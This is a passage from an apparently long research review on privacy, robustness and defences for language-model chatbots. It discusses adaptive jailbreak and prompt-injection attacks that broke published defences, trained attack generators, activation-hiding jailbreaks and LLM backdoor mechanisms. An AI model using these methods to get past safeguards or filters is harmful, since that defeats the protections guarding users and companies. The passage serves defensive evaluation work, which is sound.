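With C = 1, the private networks were only slightly easier to fool than the non-private ones, or by some measures harder. Most of the loss of robustness came from raising C to 10, which makes the noise ten times as large because its standard deviation is σC. The extra noise does not improve privacy. The last two rows have the same guarantee, because ε depends on σ and not on C. Boenisch and colleagues nevertheless conclude that private training makes models less robust.

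### Gradient masking

The custom network with σ = 2 and C = 10 was among the easiest to fool, although it had looked robust to PGD. PGD's success rate against it levelled off below 100% after about ten steps.

Boenisch and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which training makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without making the model harder to fool. In the private networks, a larger share of the gradients were exactly zero. Zero gradients give a gradient-following attack no direction to move in, even when a small change to the input would fool the model. The other gradients ranged from −200 to 200 at one layer of the custom network, compared with −10 to 10 after ordinary training.

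Signs of masking include more steps or larger changes no longer helping the attacker, and an attack without gradients doing better than one with them. The researchers also produced masking deliberately through their choice of training settings. One network trained this way seemed about 50% more robust than the ordinary one, because the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a change of 1.82 instead of 1.20. But the Boundary Attack, limited to a change of 1, fooled it 82.7% of the time. The researchers conclude that masking probably explains the earlier report of robust private models.

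### The same privacy with different settings

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, replied that private training need not make a model less adversarially robust if developers choose the right clipping limit and learning rate. Neither setting affects ε, so developers can adjust both without weakening the privacy guarantee.

In their main experiment, they trained only the last layer of a large network, pre-trained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10. They took one group of settings, chosen for accuracy, from an earlier study and searched for the settings that gave the most robustness. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range.

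| Training | Settings chosen for | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, ε = 2 | Accuracy | 92.9% | 0.2% |
| Private, ε = 2 | Robustness | 89.7% | 68.9% |
| Ordinary | Accuracy | 94.6% | 16.0% |
| Ordinary | Robustness | 94.3% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 2, with adversarial training | Robustness | 90.5% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary, with adversarial training | Robustness | 93.4% | 83.1% |

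Two models with the same privacy guarantee scored 0.2% and 68.9% under the same attack. Tuning private training only for accuracy, as most developers would, produced the weaker model. Without adversarial training, the best private model was more robust than the best non-private one, but about five points less accurate. Non-private adversarial training beat both, so private training is no substitute for it.

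Bu and Zhang attribute the benefit to clipping. They analyse a linear classifier that separates a compact group of points from a widely scattered one and learns only where to put the boundary. In ordinary training, the scattered points pull the boundary close to the compact group, so a small change is enough to push a point from that group across. Clipping limits every point's pull to the same maximum, which leaves the boundary nearer the middle. They prove that the resulting classifier is the most robust linear one against attacks of some particular size. Their analysis leaves out the noise added in differentially private training, so it supports clipping rather than differential privacy as a whole.

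One weakness of the experiments is that the main tests use only gradient-based attacks, the kind that masking defeats. Masking probably doesn't fully explain the results, because the private and ordinary models share the same frozen network below the last layer, but an attack that doesn't use gradients would have been a better check.

The results were also much less favourable when Bu and Zhang trained every layer. On photographs of faces, a change of 2/255 per pixel reduced the accuracy of both private and ordinary versions of one network to between 0.5% and 1.3%. When the attack limited the total change instead, the private versions kept 47% to 57% accuracy and the ordinary one kept 67%. Bu and Zhang had not tuned these models for robustness, and they describe the private ones as almost as robust as the ordinary ones. The result for attacks that limit the total change fits the conclusion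 of Boenisch and colleagues better.

### A ceiling that rises with the noise

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, approach the question mathematically. They study a small image network with one layer of trained neurons. Each input has two patches, one containing a feature that identifies its class and the other containing random noise. For attacks that limit the total change to ζ, the extra loss under attack satisfies:

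extra loss ≤ constant · ζ√d · (T·C/m + √(T·d)·σₙ/m + √d·σ₀)

Here T is the number of training steps, m is the number of neurons per class, d is the patch size, and σₙ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the noise added at each step and of the starting weights. The noise accumulates in the weights, and larger weights amplify any change to the input.

The paper presents this as showing that private training weakens robustness, but the formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, which can rise with the noise even if the loss itself stays the same. In a test on artificial data, the loss under attack did rise with the noise for some groups of examples. On CIFAR-10, a network with ε = 3 kept only 3% accuracy under attack, but the main results include no ordinary network for comparison. Bu and Zhang's ordinary face classifiers had zero accuracy under an attack of the same size.

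The three papers' results conflict less than their conclusions. Boenisch and colleagues found the most damage at a high clipping limit, Bu and Zhang recommend a low one, and Xu and Chen's bound falls when either the clipping limit or the noise falls. The papers disagree about whether a fully trained private network can match an ordinary one when both have good settings. Researchers could test this by training whole networks, spending equal effort tuning the private and ordinary versions, attacking them with and without gradients, and comparing pairs with equal accuracy.

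### Jailbreaks after private fine-tuning

Neither Bu and Zhang nor Xu and Chen tested language models, and both papers leave language models or the transformers they are built on to future work. A jailbreak can be any text, unlike an attack on an image classifier, which moves an input a short distance across a decision boundary. Noise in the weights could weaken refusals, but the digit experiments don't show by how much.

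DP-SGD might even preserve more of the model's original refusals than ordinary fine-tuning does, because it limits each example's influence. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews evidence that examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics tend to do the most damage. The energy supplier's explanations of bills would contain plenty of these.

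No published study appears to have measured how often jailbreaks succeed after private fine-tuning. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) comes close, because it measures both privacy leakage and resistance to attack in the same language models. However, it studies low-rank models, which replace large tables of weights with smaller ones, rather than privately trained models.

A direct test would be to fine-tune copies of one safety-trained chatbot on the same emails. One copy would be trained normally, one with clipping but no noise, and several with DP-SGD at different privacy budgets, clipping limits and learning rates. The emails have to be identical because Hsiung and colleagues found that the similarity between the fine-tuning data and the original safety examples affects how much safety a model loses. Researchers would then try handwritten jailbreaks, automatic searches that use gradients, and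 searches that use only the model's replies on each copy.

As with poisoning, the test needs an equally weak ordinary model, such as a copy that stopped training when it had learned as little about tariffs as the private copy. If the private copy were easier to jailbreak than the ordinary one, the trade-off would hold for language models. If the two were equally easy to jailbreak, any benefit or harm from private training would come from learning less.

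### Pre-training leaks little, fine-tuning a lot

Adversarial training could make a language model memorise more. It made membership inference easier in image classifiers, and the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) suggests this happens because altered examples are harder to learn, so the network memorises them. In a language model, the effect would depend on how much the model already memorises, which differs greatly between pre-training and fine-tuning.

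Pre-training uses so much text that a model sees most of it only once or a few times. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to test one of the strongest known membership attacks under these conditions. After a single pass through the data, the attack ranked a random member above a random non-member 55% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Repetition raised this rate from 62% for a model that saw all the data once to 74% for one that saw half of it twice.

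Fine-tuning is much more exposed. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare a fine-tuned model with the public model it came from, at the tokens where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. Training pushes up the probability p of the correct token with a strength of 1 − p. If the model already gives the token a 95% chance, the push is only 0.05, but at 10% it is 0.9. Wrong guesses therefore show the clearest traces of training. The attack adds up the changes in log-probability at these tokens:

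score = total of the increases / total of the decreases

If three such tokens changed by +1.2, +0.6 and −0.3, the score would be 6, which suggests that the text was in the training data.

On news articles, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 99.0% of the training-set members when Llama 2 7B was fully fine-tuned and 17.6% when it was fine-tuned with LoRA. For the smallest GPT-2, it identified 82.6% with full fine-tuning and 1.5% with LoRA. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Hayes and colleagues, who attacked pre-trained models, because an attacker has no earlier version of a pre-trained model to compare it with.

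Repetition explains only part of the difference. In another test by Ilić and colleagues, the attack identified 54.1% of members after one pass through the fine-tuning data and 90.2% after three. Fine-tuning datasets are also small, and the model trains on them last. Hayes and colleagues found that records seen late in training were easier to detect.

Model design seems to matter less. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained on fine-tuned transformers, the standard design, also worked on three other designs without further training.

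Pre-training a model with differential privacy does not protect the data later used to fine-tune it. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) planted secrets in fine-tuning data and varied how often each appeared. VaultGemma, which Google had pre-trained with differential privacy, leaked about 45% of the secrets that appeared 50 times. Clipping alone did not change this, although it delayed extraction in some other models. Adding the full privacy noise during fine-tuning had a stronger and more consistent effect.

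### Which text the model learns to defend

Some findings about fine-tuning suggest that the effect seen in classifiers could carry over to language models. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to work out an applicant's "portal number" from details in a file. The models learned the rule and memorised almost nothing when it was easy, but memorised which number belonged to which name when it was too hard. If adversarial training makes customers' emails harder to predict, it might push a model towards memorising them in the same way.

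Adversarial training of a chatbot does not normally alter the private records that an attacker wants to identify. In the image experiments, the attacker wanted to identify the same pictures that the defender had altered during training. Latent adversarial training, for example, uses harmful prompts and refusals. The model may well memorise these, but this training need not include private records such as customers' emails.

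There are exceptions, because safety data can be private too. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* tested safety filters built from four language models and found that they exposed conversations from users in vulnerable situations. Removing sensitive-looking content from the training data did not prevent this, but adding noise when the filter was in use helped. A chatbot trained on real conversations to refuse requests could have a similar problem.

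A developer could also apply adversarial training to the emails themselves. The closest evidence is in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, for which Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive. Disturbing the numbers that represent each word during training made the model more accurate on new reviews. Image classifiers, by contrast, had overfitted under adversarial training, which helped the attacker. If text models overfit less, they might also leak less, but the study did not measure privacy.

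*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) reports another trade-off in image models, one that does not depend on memorisation. The paper studies attacks that reconstruct a person's face from a face-recognition network. The attack failed on a network that had memorised its whole training set with randomly assigned names. Leakage instead rose with robustness. A network that resists small changes has to rely on features that people can see, and these make the reconstructed faces recognisable. When the researchers trained a network to rely on fragile, invisible features, the share of reconstructions that another network could identify fell from 84% to 6.5%.

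This mechanism has no obvious counterpart in a chatbot, because an attacker who extracts an account number reads it in the model's reply and does not need to reconstruct it from visual features.

### Separating refusals from memory

Safety training also makes extraction hard to measure, because a model may refuse to output text it has memorised. Claude, for example, reproduced a novel only after a jailbreak. Adversarial training strengthens refusals, so an extraction test that uses only direct requests could show less leakage even if the model had memorised as much as before, or more. Gradient masking causes a similar problem, because it makes an attack fail without removing the weakness.

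Membership inference results cannot be used to measure extraction risk either. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. An attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of those 713.

No published study seems to compare extraction from a language model before and after adversarial training. The best indirect evidence is from Meng and colleagues, who found that one kind of safety training reduced leakage of email addresses while another increased it, though neither was adversarial training.

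A small experiment could settle the matter. Researchers would fine-tune an open model on emails containing invented account numbers, some appearing once and others 10 or 50 times. They would give one copy of the fine-tuned model adversarial training on harmful prompts only, and another copy the same amount of ordinary refusal training. To make a third model, they would fine-tune the original open model again, this time perturbing the emails. For each of the three, they would measure how well membership inference works, what probability the model gives each account number, and how often the numbers can be extracted with refusals intact and with refusals removed.

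If the first copy leaked no more than the second, the energy supplier could train its chatbot against jailbreaks without exposing more customers. If only the third copy leaked more than the original model, the classifier result would hold for language models only when the defender trains against attacks on the private records themselves.

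## Whether defences against several risks have been tested hard enough

An experiment on a defended model is only as informative as the attacks it uses. Designers usually test a defence with attacks published before the defence existed. An adaptive attack imitates a real attacker, who can read about the defence first and look for a way round it.

### Twelve defences that looked strong

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 of the best-known defences for language models, many of which nobody had tested this way before. All 12 were meant to stop jailbreaks or prompt injections, and most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

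The researchers searched for attacks in four ways. They followed gradients, trained a language model to write attacks, had a language model repeatedly revise its best attempts, and ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. They used known methods but adapted them to each defence and gave them plenty of computing power.

All the main types of defence failed against adaptive attacks. Spotlighting marks the trusted text in a prompt so that the model pays more attention to it. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. PIGuard, the most resistant of the separate filters, still let through 71% of adaptive attacks. Combining several filters did not stop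 the attacks.

Another defence, MELON, runs an agent a second time with a harmless task and checks whether the agent tries to take the same actions. An attack that was not designed to get past this check succeeded 76% of the time, and one designed to get past it succeeded 95% of the time.

Circuit breakers are the most relevant case for a shared defence because they act on a model's internal states. They did well in their designers' tests, but Nasr and colleagues broke them on every harmful request tested. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a similar result by Schwinn and Geisler, who needed only three changes to an attack that the designers of circuit breakers had used. The paper also cites attacks that produce a harmful answer while keeping the model's activations indistinguishable from harmless ones. These attacks cast doubt on the idea that jailbreaks must leave a recognisable trace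 inside the model.

These results show that someone can break the defences, but not how much effort an ordinary attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues chose a promising attack for each defence and deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. They accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers, who may be the only ones interested in an energy supplier's chatbot. They also cite earlier work that broke unlearning methods and defences against backdoors, poisoning and membership inference. A defence meant to cover several risks therefore needs an adaptive test for each risk.

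### When a weak attack makes a defence look strong

Even an adaptive test can mislead if the attacker uses a poor method to search for attacks. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write prompt injections, using only the defended model's replies as feedback. Against Meta-SecAlign, the attacker trained with a standard method succeeded 5% of the time on average, about the same as fixed attacks. An attacker trained with an improved version of the method succeeded 87% of the time on the first attempt and almost always within ten. A designer who tried only the standard method could therefore have run an adaptive test and still reported an attack success rate of 5%.

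Yin and colleagues also tested seven other defences on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. None resisted the attack while keeping the model useful. The more resistant ones also blocked a lot of harmless text, so a test that ignored usefulness would have ranked them too highly.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, working as a coding agent. Adaptive attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers with a hundred attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The slower rise suggests that some tasks were much harder to attack than others.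 A stranger can send the energy supplier a hundred emails, so the single-attempt figure alone would understate the company's risk.

### Rules outside the model

Defences that do not depend on the model's judgement have done better so far, though few researchers have attacked them adaptively. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the main evidence for systems such as FIDES and CaMeL comes from fixed sets of attacks, as did the early evidence for the defences that later failed.

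Progent checks each of an agent's actions against rules about what it may do. On AgentDojo, with a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, it cut the average success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack, written with Progent in mind, succeeded 2.6% of the time. This attack used only one handwritten template, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence that Progent would resist a determined attacker.

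*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger test, in which an automated attacker learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive set-ups and eventually broke every one that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence it did not break was a filter, written in ordinary program code, that checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

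The energy supplier could use a similar filter to block other customers' account numbers, because a program can compare each reply with a list of those numbers. A filter that recognised every way of saying that Anna is behind on her payments would be much harder to write.

### Why backdoor defences cover only some backdoors

Some defences fail even against attacks that were not adapted to them, because the defences were designed for a different kind of attack. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares clean-label backdoors, where the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the desired label, with dirty-label backdoors, where the attacker also changes the labels.

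The researchers tested four defences on Llama 3.1 8B, with three datasets and three types of trigger. The table gives the average success rate of the attacks after each defence.

| Defence | Dirty-label attacks | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | About 90% |
| CRoW | 15.6% | About 90% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

The exact figures may be unreliable, because most of the paper's undefended rates for Llama in this comparison match its undefended rates for Gemma elsewhere. But the differences between the two columns are too large for this overlap to explain.

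To find out why the defences failed, the researchers examined models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared a clean model with a poisoned one, each with and without the trigger in the input. Let g be the model's preference for the attacker's label over the right one. The part of the backdoor's effect that needs both the poisoning and the trigger is:

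interaction = (change in g when the trigger is added to the poisoned model's input) − (the same change in the clean model)

For one dirty-label backdoor in Gemma, poisoning and the trigger together raised the preference for the attacker's label by 18.7. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 and poisoning alone for almost nothing, so the remaining 18.2 came from the interaction between the two.

The researchers then looked at the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor in Gemma on a news-sorting task. In the dirty-label backdoors, 27 to 35 of these features became strongly active only when the trigger was in the poisoned model's input. In the clean-label backdoors, only 10 to 16 did. Another 23 to 26 were also active in normal use and combined the backdoor with their normal function.

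Zeng and colleagues conclude that BEEAR and CRoW fail on clean-label attacks because both defences target a backdoor that is separate from the model's normal behaviour. This explanation fits the results, but the feature counts alone do not prove it.

These findings suggest that backdoors work through several mechanisms, but the researchers also found one repair that worked on both dirty-label and clean-label attacks. They identified features that behaved unusually on suspicious inputs and reset those features to their values in a clean model. On Llama, this cut the average success rate to about 6% for both kinds of attack when the researchers had a clean fine-tuned model for reference. When they had only the original pre-trained model, the average was at most 8.1% for dirty-label attacks and 9.6% for clean-label ones. Accuracy on clean inputs fell only slightly.

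The repair would probably work less well in practice than in the paper. For each backdoor, the researchers report the lowest attack success rate they could reach without losing much accuracy, but a defender who did not know the trigger could not measure that rate to choose the best setting. They did not test an attacker who knew about the repair, and they warn that such an attacker might spread a backdoor over less noticeable features. The tests covered mainly classification and a limited set of backdoors, and did not measure privacy.

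*The Model Plants the Trigger* found that defences looking for odd inputs can entirely miss backdoors activated by a word in the model's own earlier answer.

### What each defence has faced

*UniGuardian* (Lin, Lao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a shared defence against hostile inputs. It is based on the idea that prompt injections, backdoor triggers and small hostile changes all depend on a few words in the prompt. The detector hides a few words at a time and measures how much the model's predictions for its own reply change. If hiding certain words has an unusually large effect, it flags the prompt.

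The detector UniGuardian had an AUROC of 75% to 90% for prompt injections and jailbreaks, 94% to nearly 100% for backdoors, and 75% to 81% for small changes to a text that made a model misjudge its sentiment. These figures exclude failed attacks. The detector became less reliable when attackers paraphrased their prompts, because the hostile effect then depended less on particular words.

The next table compares UniGuardian with the main defences proposed or tested against more than one risk. "Proved" means that a mathematical guarantee covers the attack up to some limit. "Tested" means that researchers tried such an attack, whether or not the defence held. "Availability" refers to denial-of-service attacks, and adaptive attacks include automatic searches run directly against the defended model.

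| Defence | Poisoning | Evasion | Membership inference | Extraction | Availability | Adaptive attack | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy in training | Proved | Tested, on images | Proved | Tested | Not tested | Proved, for training data | 3 billion parameters (poisoning) |
| Joint certificate for training data and input | Proved | Proved | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Proved | None, images only |
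| Latent adversarial training | Tested | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Tested | 8 billion |
| Circuit breakers | Tested | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Tested | 9 billion |
| LIRA | Tested | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Tested | 9 billion |
| BEAT | Tested | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Tested | GPT-3.5 Turbo, size undisclosed |
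| UniGuardian | Tested | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Tested | 70 billion |
| FIDES | Not tested | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | GPT-4o and o1, sizes undisclosed |

The proofs hold only within narrow limits. For example, the proof for differential privacy covers only a few poisoned records at the usual privacy budgets, and the joint certificate covers only small changes to an image. The private training used for the joint certificate also gives some protection against membership inference.

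A defence listed as "tested" may have done well against some attacks and badly against others. Yi and colleagues tried several ways of evading BEAT. Its AUROC stayed above 99% when they planted only 10 poisoned examples instead of 50. It fell to 93.7% when the trigger was a type of sentence structure rather than a word, or to 96.5% if BEAT used three probes. Against an attacker who knew the probe, BEAT did worse than guessing.

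The rows also combine results from different models. Easley and Farquhar, for example, trained separate models for each risk. Lin and colleagues tested small hostile changes on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters but backdoors only on an 8-billion-parameter model, so they did not test any one model against all three attacks. The differential privacy entries come from several studies.

The tests did not include denial-of-service attacks on any of these defences, although attackers might be able to exploit false alarms from BEAT or UniGuardian, as they can with other safety filters.

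### A fair joint test

Wang and Luan's proposed standard, in which evaluators combine attacks and report the worst result, would fill many of these gaps. For the energy supplier's chatbot, a joint test could start with one open model and one set of emails containing invented account numbers. The evaluators would fine-tune one version with the defence and two without it. One of the undefended versions would serve as a control and be no more accurate than the defended version.

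A defence's designers would choose every setting before the attacks began and keep it for all of them. A detector, for example, would use the same threshold for jailbreaks, triggers and injected emails. This rule would prevent designers from using one setting to stop backdoors and another to preserve privacy, even though a company can run only one at a time.

A separate team with full knowledge of the defence would then attack the model. It would plant poisoned emails before training, and after training it would try jailbreaks, prompt injection, membership inference, extraction and denial of service. The team should attempt extraction both with the model's refusals intact and with them removed.

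The attackers should also be free to combine methods. Poisoned emails might make a genuine account number easier to extract, or an injected email might contain the trigger for a planted backdoor. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) reports that the second combination defeats existing defences against prompt injection. A defence could therefore pass separate tests for backdoors and prompt injection but fail when an attacker uses both.

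Automated attacks alone would not test a defence hard enough. Where Nasr and colleagues compared the two directly, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. They also warn that the models used to grade attacks can make mistakes or be fooled, so people should check a sample of the results. Reporting how often attacks succeed after one, ten and a hundred attempts would help a company judge the risk from a persistent attacker.

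The evaluators should measure the defence's drawbacks on the same defended model and publish them next to the attack results. For the chatbot, these would include wrong answers about tariffs, refusals of ordinary requests, delay and computing costs. Otherwise, a chatbot that refused every message could get an excellent security score.

Even a thorough test can only show that a capable team with a stated budget failed to break a defence, so it cannot prove that the defence is secure.

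### How an average can hide a doubled risk

Suppose a joint test produced the following results. The numbers are invented.

| Attack | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoor adds a fraudulent link | 24% | 12% |
| A jailbreak produces a harmful answer | 20% | 10% |
| An attacker extracts a customer's account number | 16% | 32% |
| Average | 20% | 18% |

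The defence halves two risks and doubles the third. The average attack success rate falls from 20% to 18%, but an attacker who can choose the easiest attack now succeeds 32% of the time instead of 24%.

The average also treats all three kinds of harm as equally serious. Suppose a successful fraudulent link costs the energy supplier £5,000, a harmful answer £1,000 and a leaked account number £20,000. If an attacker tries each attack once, the expected cost without the defence is:

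0.24 × £5,000 + 0.20 × £1,000 + 0.16 × £20,000 = £4,600

With the defence, it is:

0.12 × £5,000 + 0.10 × £1,000 + 0.32 × £20,000 = £7,100

The defence therefore raises the expected cost by more than half. A company that had fine-tuned its chatbot only on public documents would have no account numbers to lose, and the defence would cut its expected cost from £1,400 to £700. The energy supplier should reject the defence and the other company might adopt it, so evaluators need to publish the result for each attack separately.
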